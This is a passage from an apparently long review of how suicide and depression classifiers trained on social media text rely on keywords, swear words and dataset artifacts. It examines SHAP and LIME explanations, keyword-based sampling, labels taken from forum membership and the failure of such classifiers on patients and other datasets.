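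The paper also defends some of the false alarms. The classifier flagged one depression post that mentioned a suicide hotline and long-lasting distress, and the paper calls this flag "clinically favorable" because a person at high risk might otherwise go unnoticed. Accepting such false alarms is sensible for screening, but it makes the highlights harder to judge. If a wrong flag driven by "hotline" is always excused as caution, no result could show that the classifier relies too heavily on the word.

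The lists are also based on few posts. The test set had 84 suicidal posts. The classifier caught about 70 of them and mislabeled about 20 depression posts as suicidal. With so few posts, a handful of writers who swear a lot could put a swear word in the top five. Islam and colleagues wanted their explainability analysis to show whether the classifier had learned real signs of suicidal thinking or the quirks of noisy labels. But it doesn't test whether removing the top words changes the predictions, so it can't distinguish between the two.

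Ur Rehman, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media*, report that "die" has the highest average SHAP value in suicidal posts. Their system, which combines BERT with other networks, sorted posts as neutral, depressed or suicidal with 93.1% accuracy. It also uses 45 hand-built measurements of each post, including counts of single words, sentiment scores and totals from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories such as sadness. The rest of the top ten by SHAP value includes the sadness total, "end it", "goodbye" and "worthless", but no swear words.

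The "die" in this ranking is one of the hand-built word counts. It has the same value in "I want to die" and "My phone is about to die", so its high rank is unusually direct evidence that a keyword matters to the system, although the network can combine the count with BERT's representation of the whole post. The researchers say the system doesn't rely solely on explicit keywords, citing one post that it correctly classified as suicidal, whose writer feels they are "slowly disappearing". But the system may have learned "disappear" as another keyword, since one of the examples labelled suicidal that they print from their datasets is "Sometimes I just want to disappear forever."

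In the same paper, removing the 45 hand-built measurements lowered accuracy only from 93.1% to 91.4%. The separate count of "die" is one of those measurements, so it can't account for much of the system's performance, whatever its SHAP rank. But BERT still receives the word as part of the post, so the comparison doesn't show how the system would perform if the word were missing. Ur Rehman and colleagues leave fuller tests of each component to future work, and they haven't tried the system with human reviewers.

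"Goodbye" pushes posts towards "suicidal" in Ur Rehman and colleagues' system but away from it in Islam and colleagues' system, although the National Institute of Mental Health lists saying goodbye as a warning sign. The data, the other categories and the attribution methods all differ, so any of them could be responsible. A clinician who saw "goodbye" in red in the first system might well approve, but another classifier might not treat the word the same way.

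### Posts chosen by keyword

Highlights can also reflect how researchers chose their posts. Bouktif, Khanday and Ouni (2025), in *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19*, started with 348,110 Reddit records and kept 3,154, or 0.9%. A post had to contain a term such as "COVID", "lockdown" or "quarantine", have a negative, sad or fearful tone, and score above 0.5 on an automatic measure of toxicity. Of the remaining posts, 1,338 were labelled "suicidal". The best classifier was 93.65% accurate.

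LIME and SHAP identified "covid", "covid-19", "live", "life", "die", "stop" and "myself" as important terms. Bouktif and colleagues read the COVID terms as a sign that distress about the pandemic can contribute to suicidal thinking. They conclude that the pandemic added new features that lead to suicidal tendencies, and report a significant increase in suicidal thinking associated with the pandemic.

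The data can't support these conclusions. The researchers selected posts that mentioned the pandemic, so pandemic words would be expected in the suicidal ones. This also explains why the common phrases in these posts differed from those in posts that didn't mention COVID. An attribution measures a word's effect on a classifier's score, not an event's effect on a person. Measuring a rise in suicidal thinking would require a sample of people or posts chosen without regard to topic.

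The toxicity filter probably favoured posts with aggressive or obscene wording in both categories, and it would have excluded many quiet ones like the pet post, so the highlights can't show how the classifier would treat such quiet posts. The researchers describe one relevant mistake, in which a component of their system classified "I can't handle this anymore, I'm just tired of fighting" as non-suicidal. They checked the classifier's accuracy by retraining and testing it on ten different splits of the data, but they did not test the explanations.

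### When the top words are ordinary

Some systems highlight everyday words rather than alarming ones. In *Enhanced Suicidal Ideation Detection from Social Media Using a CNN-BiLSTM Hybrid Model* (2025), the words with the highest SHAP values across the dataset are "last", "bad" and "long". The researchers explain that "last" strongly raises the score when it appears in a certain context. A ranking of single words doesn't show whether that context was "my last day", "last night" or something else.

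*Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Text with Interpretable Deep Learning* used a network of similar design and reported that it focused on hopelessness and self-harm. That finding came from individual test posts, whereas the ranking with "last" at the top covers a whole dataset, so some of the difference may come from the choice of display. A developer can easily find a few posts with sensible highlights to print, while a ranking across all posts also includes words that nobody would have chosen as illustrations.

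Ordinary words are even more prominent in work on the medical notes of US veterans. In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) compared 4,584 veterans who died by suicide with 22,657 similar veterans who were alive on the same dates. The outcome is a recorded death, so it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text or on a forum's name. They left out notes from the last six days before each death to avoid records of the final crisis.

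The system doesn't predict from words directly, so the researchers had to derive the highlights in several steps:

1. A language model represents each token in a note as 768 numbers, which depend partly on the surrounding words.
2. Software averages the numbers over the whole note, leaving a single set of 768.
3. A second model, built from decision trees, uses these averages to predict whether the patient died by suicide.
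4. SHAP calculates how much each of the averages contributed to the prediction.
5. For the most important averages, software compares each word's own numbers with those of the whole note. The words that differ most get the highest importance.

The last step measures how much a word stands out from its note, not how much the prediction would change without it. In a 500-word note, each word directly contributes only about 1/500 of the average, so even a word that stands out sharply may have little effect on the prediction.

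The researchers ran the procedure with three language models and listed the 40 highest-ranked words for each. One list starts with "harm", "minute", "done", "thought" and "suicide". Another starts with "blood", "shift" and "minute", and has "suicide" in 33rd place. The third, from a model called BigBird, starts with "call", "name", "note", "veteran" and "time", and doesn't contain "suicide". BigBird still predicted best or nearly best of the three in most comparisons.

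Levy and colleagues conclude that the most influential words consistently reflect clinically important themes, including suicide attempts, crisis, pain and poor sleep. This conclusion fits the first list much better than the third. When they grouped notes by topic, words about skin and bowels were also prominent, and they suggest these may be indirect signs of vulnerability, for example through chronic illness. That is plausible, but the words could also reflect the type of ward or the use of a standard form. The researchers report no test that would distinguish these explanations.

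The system's predictions were weak. Using text alone, it had at most a 0.644 probability of scoring a randomly chosen veteran who died above a randomly chosen one who didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. Even a fully faithful highlight would therefore often explain a wrong score.

To protect patients' privacy, the researchers had a language model rewrite the sample notes they display, while keeping selected words of high importance. They then ran the rewritten notes through the system, coloured the words, and cut the results down for clarity. This was a reasonable way to protect patients, but readers can't tell from the pictures how the highlights would look on a typical note.

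### A word list as the classifier

*Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* (Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built to be simple, which avoided the problem of explaining a complicated one. The team studied 17,564 Hebrew chats from Sahar, an Israeli crisis helpline. Sahar's volunteers had marked about 17% of the chats as containing explicit suicidal thoughts, and three psychologists who reviewed 600 of them without seeing the marks largely agreed.

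One system uses a lexicon of 20 categories, including hopelessness, loneliness, self-harm and previous suicide attempts. Each category has between 20 and more than 400 phrases, drawn from psychological theories, established questionnaires and 200 real chats. Software counts the matches in each chat, and logistic regression gives each category a weight, expressed as an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that more phrases from a category go with higher odds of suicidal thinking. Among women, the ratio was 1.29 for previous attempts, 1.24 for hopelessness and 1.17 for self-harm. Among men, hopelessness had the highest ratio, at 1.29.

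The classifier consists of these weights, so it needs no separate attribution method. Colouring the matched phrases would show exactly what the classifier had used. However, it can't recognize anything outside its lists. On chats held back for testing, 72.8% of its flags were right, but it found only 48.4% of the chats with explicit suicidal thoughts. Grimland and colleagues acknowledge that a lexicon can't capture the full variety of language, and suggest combining it with more flexible models.

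Their results also show why even a faithful explanation needs careful reading. Among women, phrases about bullying had an odds ratio of 0.91, meaning that more such phrases went with lower odds of suicidal thinking. A display that coloured "bullied" blue could suggest that bullying protects people. The researchers give a more likely explanation, which is that everyone who contacts the helpline is in distress, and many who write about bullying came for help with that, so within this group the topic is associated with lower odds of suicidal thinking. In a sample of the general public, the same phrases might well be associated with higher odds.

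## Are swearing and violent words real signs of distress?

Classifiers often highlight violent words because distressed people use them. In "I want to kill myself", the word "kill" is most of the evidence, and a clinician would highlight it too.

Researchers' labelling rules rely on such statements. For *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, Hasan and Saquer (2026) collected 37,821 posts and had two coders independently label 756 of them. The coders counted a post as suicidal if it expressed an overt intention, discussed past attempts or included concrete planning. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and have a maximum of 1, were 0.85 and 0.90. The clinicians who labelled Tan and colleagues' indirect messages agreed with each other much less.

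Explicit statements of distress are also common on forums meant for disclosing it. For *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), two psychologists reviewed the posting histories of 150 people who had written on Reddit's suicide forum. In 84% of cases, the person's first post there explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis.

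The evidence that swearing signals distress is weaker. Hasan and Saquer found more swear words in suicidal posts and took this as a sign of emotional intensity, but they give no rates. Their suicidal posts came from the suicide forum, and the others came from forums on subjects such as social anxiety, confidence and geopolitics, so some of the difference may reflect how people write about geopolitics.

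### Words measured against clinical scales

Studies that compare people's words with their answers to clinical questionnaires avoid this problem. Most count words with LIWC, the program that sorts words into psychological categories. They usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues (2026) asked 445 young psychiatric patients in Turkey to complete 24 sentences with openings such as "My mother…" (*Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*). Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict 1,006 Twitter users' depression scores from the categories of words they used (*Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*). Husain, Wasif and Fatima (2023) surveyed 253 people in Pakistan about swearing and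 mood (*Profanity as a Self-Defense Mechanism and an Outlet for Emotional Catharsis*).

| Study | Language measure | Compared with | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albayrak and colleagues | Anger words | Depression | 0.22 |
| Albayrak and colleagues | Anger words | Conduct problems | 0.25 |
| Albayrak and colleagues | All negative-emotion words | Depression | 0.35 |
| Albayrak and colleagues | References to oneself | Depression | −0.01 |
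| Kelley and colleagues | Model using many word categories | Depression | 0.16 |
| Husain and colleagues | Use of profanity | Depression | −0.18 |

A correlation of 0.22 is real but small. If both measures followed a bell curve, then in a random pair of patients, the one who used more anger words would be the more depressed one about 57% of the time. Anger words were also at least as closely related to conduct problems, such as fighting and losing one's temper, so they don't distinguish depression from conduct problems.

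Kelley and colleagues' depression model also lacked specificity, predicting general anxiety slightly better (0.21) than depression itself. Age and gender alone predicted depression slightly better than the words did. But when the researchers statistically removed the overlap between conditions, anger words became the feature most associated with a combined measure of anxiety and depression.

The evidence on swearing is mixed. *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media* reports more swearing among depressed users than among others. *Frankly, we do give a damn* cites research on women with arthritis or breast cancer in which swearing was associated with increases in depressive symptoms. But in Husain and colleagues' survey, people who swore more were less depressed, stressed and anxious. The researchers suggest that swearing releases emotion, although a one-time survey of a convenience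 sample can't establish that.

Results for suicide risk are also inconsistent. In *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, each 1% increase in anger words in the answers to one interview question was associated with 2.91 times the odds of suicide risk (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 8.55), but anger words were not among the features that mattered across three or more questions. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* found no difference in negative-emotion words between suicidal and non-suicidal recordings, and no language feature remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

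Even words about death give mixed results. They were the only LIWC category reliably associated with depression in *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression*, but Albayrak and colleagues found no such link in their patients' short answers.

Less dramatic words can be as good a sign of distress as violent ones. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* (Efe, Baldofski and colleagues, 2024) analysed the messages of 6,962 users of a German crisis chat for young people. The odds that a counsellor had noted psychiatric symptoms were 11% higher for each additional percentage point of negations, such as "not" and "never". The figure was 15% for negative-emotion words and 5% for "I" and similar pronouns.

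### From a group difference to a single post

A word can be much more common among distressed writers and still be weak evidence about any one post. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts come from people at risk, and that swear words appear in 30% of those posts and in 15% of the rest. Swear words then appear in 30 at-risk posts and 1,485 other posts. A post with a swear word has about a 2% chance of coming from someone at risk, compared with 1% for all posts. Flagging every post with a swear word would also miss 70 of the 100 at-risk posts.

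Suppose that a plain statement of suicidal intent appears in 40% of the at-risk posts and in 0.1% of the others. Then 40 at-risk posts and about 10 others contain such a statement, so a post with one has an 80% chance of coming from someone at risk. The statement is 400 times as common in at-risk posts as in the others, compared with twice as common for the swear word.

Research data can hide this difference. In a dataset with 5,000 suicidal posts and 5,000 other posts, the same swearing rates would give 1,500 suicidal posts and 750 other posts that contain a swear word. Two-thirds of the posts with swearing would be suicidal, so swearing would look like strong evidence that a post is suicidal.

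Choosing cases by keyword exaggerates the effect further. When Kelley and colleagues counted people as depressed if their tweets contained depression-related keywords, a classifier identified the "depressed" users with 84% accuracy. When they used a clinical questionnaire instead, accuracy was 57%. Only half of the people who had used the keywords met the questionnaire's cut-off for depression.

### The same word from different writers

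Swearing is part of ordinary speech. *I swear it's not Tourette's!* reports that taboo words make up about 0.5% of the words people say in a day, and links swearing to extraversion as well as hostility. *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media* found that swearing varied with age among both depressed and other users. A classifier trained on one age group or forum could therefore misclassify another group's normal style as distress.

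The best evidence on group differences concerns pronouns. Many studies have linked frequent use of "I" to depression, a link researchers often attribute to self-focus. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested this on the posts of 868 US Facebook users, half Black and half White, who were matched for age and gender and had completed a standard depression questionnaire. Use of "I" increased with depression scores among White users but not among Black users, who used "I" more overall. Language about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging was also associated with depression only in White users.

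The scores from a model trained on White users' posts correlated with depression at 0.39 for other White users, but at only 0.13 for Black users. A model trained on Black users' posts did no better for other Black users, also at 0.13, so adding more Black users to the training data may not be enough. A classifier that counted "I" as a sign of depression would also tend to give Black users higher scores without detecting more depression.

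De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting may explain the result, because Facebook posts are highly public and people who face prejudice may save talk of mental illness for private conversations. That is plausible, and Rai and colleagues themselves suggest that other markers, such as tone of voice, might work better. But neither point helps a classifier that reads public posts. A more recent paper, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, still describes the evidence for the racial difference as emerging.

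The word "I" is also a less reliable marker of distress in some languages. Albayrak and colleagues found no link with symptoms in Turkish, even when they counted verb endings that mean "I" along with the pronoun itself. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link in Korean patients either, and notes that Korean speakers often leave pronouns out. Rai and colleagues did not examine swearing separately, so their results can't show whether it is also less reliable in some languages.

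### Violent words used as jokes

A classifier that takes figurative language literally, such as "killing" in the commute post, raises a false alarm. This can have serious consequences when the reviewer is a school official. But people also use jokes and metaphors to express real suicidal thoughts, so treating all figurative language as harmless would be unsafe.

To study this overlap, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026), in *FigSIM*, labelled 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for suicide memes. They labelled each meme for figurative language, such as irony or metaphor, and for severity. The severity labels ranged from no suicidal content, through a wish to be dead, to attempts and death. Only 146 memes had no figurative expression. Annotators agreed moderately on figurative language (kappa 0.56) and better on severity (0.65).

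The researchers tested 16 models on 208 of the memes. The best macro-F1 was 0.70 for identifying the type of figurative language and 0.72 for severity. Models given only the memes' text scored no higher than 0.50 on severity. The best score for detecting content such as depictions of methods or protective messages was 0.59.

The best severity model tended to rate the more severe memes too low, especially when they were figurative. This happened even when models had correctly recognized the figurative language. A model therefore has to work out what a joke expresses as well as recognize it as a joke.

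Commercial moderation tools had similar trouble. Microsoft's Azure tool flagged 30% of the memes with no suicidal severity as self-harm content, compared with 27% of those expressing a wish to be dead and 62% of those expressing suicidal ideation. Some flags in the first group may have been reasonable, since all the memes came from a suicide-themed forum. The labels describe the memes, not the people who made them, so these results don't measure how well a tool finds people at risk.

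### Distress without violent words

The opposite error is to miss distress in posts like the pet post. Shimgekar and colleagues cite an estimate that only 46.3% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them. Among the 150 people whose histories the study's psychologists reviewed, 87% had posted nothing explicitly suicidal before their first post on the suicide forum. The other 13% had expressed distress only vaguely.

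The researchers then tried to predict who would go on to post there. They compared 500 people who did with 500 who had never posted in a mental-health forum, using only what the first group wrote beforehand. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.95, and adding posts from people in the user's network improved performance. This is good evidence that signals exist before anyone uses an explicit phrase. However, many of the first group may already have been writing about depression or anxiety, while the comparison group had avoided forums on those subjects, so the model may have detected an interest in mental health more than suicidal thinking.

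In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write test posts that only imply suicidal thoughts. The model turned direct thoughts of death into indirect images, such as staring at a blank screen, and placed them in situations such as a factory closure. The researchers kept 1,308 posts that two annotators agreed contained suicidal ideation. They gave these posts to eight language models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was suitable. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama-3-70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5.

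Li and colleagues conclude that most of the models struggle to detect implicit suicidal thinking, but a poor reply doesn't prove that a model failed to detect the danger. When the researchers added a warning that the writer had been expressing existential concerns, the share of suitable replies fell for six of the eight models. If the only problem had been failure to detect the distress, the warning should have helped. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

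*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 1,605 posts from the same source. A BERT classifier trained on Reddit detected 97% of the suicidal posts in its Reddit test set and 88% of the implicit ones. GPT-5 detected 52% of the implicit posts when prompted to judge as a balanced expert, and 99% when prompted to be extremely sensitive.

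The sensitive version did much worse on Reddit, where half the test posts were harmless. Its F1 of 0.71 implies that only about 55% of its flags were right, barely better than the 50% it would get by flagging everything. The implicit set contains no harmless posts, so a program that flagged every post would get a perfect score. This also makes BERT's 88% hard to interpret, because BERT may flag any long, sad post. A better test would include equally gloomy posts by people who are not suicidal, and posts like the one about Biscuit but written by people who are moving abroad.

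### When a word is evidence

A word in a post is evidence if it helps express something that bears on the writer's risk, such as an intention, a plan, a past attempt or a wish to be dead. If distressed people use the word more often than others do, but it doesn't help express any of these things in the post, it is merely correlated with the label.

A reviewer can test whether a highlighted word is evidence of distress by restating the post plainly without it. If the restatement needs another word for the same dangerous idea, the highlighted word is evidence.

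| Invented post | Highlighted word | Plain restatement | Role of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to kill myself" | "kill" | The writer intends to die by suicide | Evidence of intent |
| "This fucking commute is killing me" | "killing" | The journey is exhausting | Correlated only |
| "I'm so fucking tired of being alive" | "fucking" | The writer no longer wants to live | Correlated only; the evidence is "tired of being alive" |
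| "Everyone will manage fine without me" | "without" | The writer thinks nobody needs them | Evidence, but only as part of the sentence |

The swear word in the third post conveys how strongly the writer feels, so a reviewer might reasonably respond sooner. But the post would need attention even without that word, and the commute post, which contains the same word, doesn't need any.

Restating a post shows what a word contributes to its meaning. Finding out how the classifier used that word requires a separate test, such as comparing the classifier's scores on edited versions of the post.

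## How does a classifier come to depend on keywords?

A classifier learns from posts that already have labels. Training software compares the classifier's score for each post with the label, then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the difference. This procedure doesn't check why a score was right, so if the word "killing" is enough to match most of the labels, training strengthens the classifier's response to "killing", whatever the writers meant by it.

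The arithmetic is easiest to follow in logistic regression, which has one weight per word. After each post, the weight of every word in it changes by

step size × (label − score)

where the label is 1 for "suicidal" and 0 for "not suicidal". Suppose a training set has equal numbers of suicidal and other posts, "killing" appears in 8% of the first group and 2% of the second, and the model uses no other word. The weight settles at ln(0.08/0.02) − ln(0.92/0.98), or about 1.45, so the word multiplies the odds of "suicidal" by about 4.3. Only the two percentages matter.

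The formula also shows how an easy cue can keep a classifier from learning to use better evidence. A suicidal post with a score of 0.50 changes the weights of its words by 0.50 times the step size. Once a keyword has raised the score to 0.98, the same post changes them by only 0.02 times the step size, a twenty-fifth as much. Transformers can represent context, but they learn by the same kind of correction, so they learn little about using context when keywords are enough to predict the labels. Whether keywords are enough depends on how researchers chose and labelled the posts.

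### Labelling posts without reading them

Distant supervision labels texts using a proxy, such as the forum they came from, without anyone reading each one. It is cheap and avoids the privacy problems of patient records. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) catalogued 102 datasets in *On the State of Social Media Data for Mental Health Research*. Of these, 43 relied on matching text patterns, 24 on community membership or similar ties, and 22 on clinical questionnaires. Some datasets combined methods, and 23 of the 43 that used text patterns also included labelling by hand. The largest datasets tended to have the noisiest labels. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) criticized studies that still infer a diagnosis from forum membership or a public statement.

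Some researchers collect posts by searching for alarming terms. *WET* (2025) collected tweets by searching for 90 words and phrases related to suicide and its causes, then found that many of the matches were news reports, promotions or discussions of terrorism, with phrases such as "suicide bomb". If researchers labelled every match "suicidal" and took the other class from tweets without these phrases, a classifier could reproduce the labels by searching for them. Having people read and label the matches helps, because both classes then contain the keywords. But the pet post contains no obvious search term, so it would probably never enter the data, and the classifier would not be trained on posts like it.

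**Self-reported diagnoses.** Other researchers search for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and apply the label to the writer's other posts too. *Then and Now* (2022) questions using a single disclosure to label posts from periods of varying length. Someone who disclosed a diagnosis in 2016 may have recovered by 2020, and some of their posts even in 2016 were about unrelated subjects. Harrigian and colleagues also cite evidence that pattern matching can mistake insincere disclosures for real ones up to 10% of the time. Because the disclosure reveals the label, some researchers hide the names of conditions before training. Even then, the data over-represent people willing to discuss a diagnosis in public, so the language of treatment and awareness campaigns can become a surface cue.

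**Forum membership.** *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2024) collected 37,821 Reddit posts and labelled all 18,566 from the suicide forum, r/SuicideWatch, as suicidal and the rest as non-suicidal. The other forums covered subjects it described as unrelated to suicidal factors, such as social anxiety, bipolar disorder and geopolitics. That description is doubtful for a bipolar forum. In the Social Media Screener's data, the writer who wanted to die "just to spite my father" had posted on one. Hasan and Saquer describe a benchmark with the same number of posts from the same forums, and their two coders labelled only 2% of it.

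Forum labels also favour explicit wording. Shimgekar and colleagues examined first posts on r/SuicideWatch, and most disclosed distress outright, which people rarely do on a forum about geopolitics. Ghanadian and colleagues note that existing datasets over-represent some topics and leave out others.

### The word "filler"

One widely reused dataset contrasts posts from r/SuicideWatch with posts from r/teenagers, a general forum. Its compiler, the Kaggle user nikhileswarkomati, explains in *Suicide And Depression Detection* that no public dataset for detecting suicidal thinking could be found at the time. Access was a common problem. Harrigian and colleagues catalogued 102 datasets but could confirm only three as available without restriction. *Robin* (2022), which presents another collection of posts about suicide, reports that emails to the makers of related datasets received no replies.

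The Kaggle collection includes posts to r/SuicideWatch from its creation in December 2008 to January 2021, labelled by forum. Published descriptions differ on how a third forum, r/depression, was handled. The compiler says posts from r/depression have their own label, "depression". Ajayi and colleagues, who used 232,074 posts with only two labels, say the posts came from r/SuicideWatch, r/depression and r/teenagers. Song and colleagues, who used 231,998 posts after cleaning, name only r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, and say explicit suicidal thinking dominates the data. In both accounts of the two-label version, no posts from r/depression are labelled non-suicidal, so a classifier can do well by responding to misery in general.

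A classifier can also use cues that have nothing to do with mental health. In Ajayi and colleagues' list of the ten most characteristic words of the non-suicidal class, "filler" comes ninth. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, one post asks for good Halloween movies and then repeats "filler" about thirty times, probably to reach a minimum length. Repetition raises a word's rank, so a fairly small number of padded posts could have put "filler" in the top ten.

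The list describes the data and doesn't show whether MentalBERT, Ajayi and colleagues' best classifier, used the word "filler". But the word predicts the non-suicidal label, so training would tend to make the classifier give posts containing it a lower score. A suicidal teenager who padded a post in the same way might then get a lower score than one who didn't. A reviewer who saw "filler" highlighted in blue would easily recognize the fault. Ordinary teenage subjects, such as school or games, could lower scores in the same way without looking suspicious.

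Training on r/teenagers posts can somewhat reduce a classifier's reliance on violent and profane words, because some of these posts contain such words but are labelled "non-suicide". In one example on Hugging Face, the writer swears at whoever gave them COVID-19 and tells that person to die. *Robin* has a separate category for flippant references to suicide, and r/teenagers is one of its sources. The more posts like these a training set contains, the more errors a classifier makes by responding to "die" alone, and the more training pushes it to use context.

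Supportive posts can cause similar errors. *Menta* (2025) describes a model that treated a post as a sign of suicidal behaviour even though the post included the advice "Please don't kill yourself". The paper attributes the error to misleading words that outweighed the supportive content, and suggests that the post's length made it worse.

To check their labels, Ajayi and colleagues had two authors classify 300 posts, spread evenly over all ten categories, without seeing the original labels. The two agreed well with each other (kappa 0.76) and with the dataset's labels (0.71 and 0.94), and the researchers concluded that the labels were reliable. The agreement suggests that the labels are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that assigning them requires understanding the post, because a person can also guess that a post belongs in "bipolar" when it contains that word. About 30 posts per category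 is also too few to reveal an oddity like "filler".

### Early tests on patients and other datasets

A classifier that has learned the quirks of its training data should do worse on people whose labels come from a different source. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues tested this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). They trained three classifiers on Twitter users with stand-in labels and a fourth on patients with a clinical diagnosis, then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person with the label above a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

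| Source of the training labels | Score on similar data | Score on the patient test |
|---|---|---|
| Following a schizophrenia support group's account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Tweeting about having a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| The same, with psychiatrists judging the tweets genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that scored best on its own kind of data did worst on patients. Its schizophrenia examples were followers of a support group, who probably include professionals, charities and carers as well as patients, and many of them tweet about mental health. The words "mental", "health" and "illness" therefore pushed people towards the schizophrenia label, and the classifier mislabelled a healthy participant who had written about a "mental screenshot of notes". Swear words pushed people towards the healthy label, so it missed a patient who swore a lot. In Islam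 and colleagues' classifier, however, a swear word was among the top words pushing posts towards "suicidal". Swearing can thus count as a sign of illness or of health, depending on which groups the researchers compared.

The test included only 29 people, so the exact scores are uncertain. The platform also changed, since 99% of the posts from patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. This change probably explains part of the fall, as *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found that depression classifiers lost substantial accuracy when moved between platforms. It also identified confounding factors that can make such classifiers look better than they are.

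Classifiers can transfer poorly even between datasets from the same platform. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) compared models across three similar depression datasets that came from one platform but were built in different ways. An ordinary BERT classifier often did worse on a new dataset than models restricted to the symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The paper attributes this to shortcuts BERT learned from how each dataset was built.

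### Human labels against automatic ones

Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, asked whether human and automatic labels reward different features of a text. The study used 12,906 posts from four English datasets, with labels for whether a post expressed stress or distress. It divided the information in each post into three "channels":

- Character strings: 500 sequences of three to five characters, which capture words and parts of words.
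- Grammar: six measurements, five based on parts of speech and one on the share of absolutist words such as "always".
- Style: 154 measurements, including sentence rhythm, punctuation, negation and counts of words in categories such as emotion.

Simple linear models trained on these features had the following macro-F1 scores.

| Dataset | Labels | Posts | Strings | Style | Style and strings | Style and grammar |
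|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaddit (Reddit) | Human | 715 | 0.634 | 0.739 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Twitter-gold | Human | 2,863 | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.617 | 0.690 |
| Twitter-auto | Automatic | 6,218 | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.567 | 0.455 |
| Reddit-combi | Automatic | 3,110 | 0.611 | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.689 |

Adding string features to style features lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.072 on the human-labelled datasets and raised it by an average of 0.020 on the automatically labelled ones. Hassan calls the drop "lexical interference" and argues that classifiers score well on automatic labels by using keywords and on human labels by using the way people express distress.

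The average gain of 0.020 comes entirely from Twitter. Adding strings lowered the score on the other three datasets, including by 0.023 on Reddit-combi. Words may not have caused these drops, because adding just six grammar measurements to style lowered the Dreaddit score by 0.049, almost as much as adding 500 strings. When a model already had style and grammar, adding strings made almost no difference on any dataset. Models with grammar features used a different fitting method that discards more features, so some of the "interference" may come from that method.

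**The difference in differences.** To put the gap between label sources into one number, Hassan borrowed a method from economics:

DoD = [Mₕ(style and grammar) − Mₕ(strings)] − [Mₐ(style and grammar) − Mₐ(strings)]

DoD stands for "degree of divergence", M is macro-F1, and h and a stand for human and automatic labels. Subtracting the strings' score cancels anything that makes a dataset harder by the same amount for both sets of features. With human labels, style and grammar features scored 0.056 higher than strings on Dreaddit and 0.029 higher on Twitter-gold, an average of about 0.043. With automatic labels, they scored 0.067 lower on Twitter and 0.078 higher on Reddit, an average of about 0.006 higher. The DoD is the difference between these averages, 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.065.

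Hassan also calculated the DoD for Twitter alone, to rule out differences between platforms, and got 0.096. But the same calculation for Reddit alone gives a negative result, 0.056 − 0.078 = −0.022. Using style alone instead of style and grammar changes the Reddit figure to +0.035, so its sign depends on which features represent structure.

The confidence interval comes from resampling posts within the four datasets, so it can't show what the result would be on a fifth. A permutation check, which tests whether the pattern could arise without a real difference between label sources, gave p = 0.092, or 0.166 after correction for multiple tests. Neither value is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Hassan reports this result but gives more weight to the resampling.

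Hassan then removed the words from the human-labelled posts and kept only traces of their grammar. The style model's macro-F1 barely changed on Dreaddit (0.739 to 0.734) and fell from 0.701 to 0.666 on Twitter-gold. Hassan concludes that the style model doesn't depend mainly on particular words. On Dreaddit, however, the model scored 0.742 on a scrambled version of the text, which was meant as a destructive control. Because scrambling didn't lower the score, the Dreaddit test can't show which information the model needs. The Twitter result is better evidence, because scrambling there lowered the score to 0.621.

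The human-labelled tweets went through a step to remove stress keywords, and Hassan describes no such step for the automatically labelled ones. That difference alone could make words less useful under human labels. Twitter-auto also labels a tweet by whether its author reported a diagnosis, so many positive tweets may express no distress. Even MentalBERT reached only 0.418 on Twitter-auto, compared with 0.715 on Twitter-gold. Reddit-combi was assembled for the study, and 88% of its posts are positive. Hassan reports no measure of agreement between the people who labelled Twitter-gold, and acknowledges that a firm causal conclusion would require giving the same posts both human and automatic labels.

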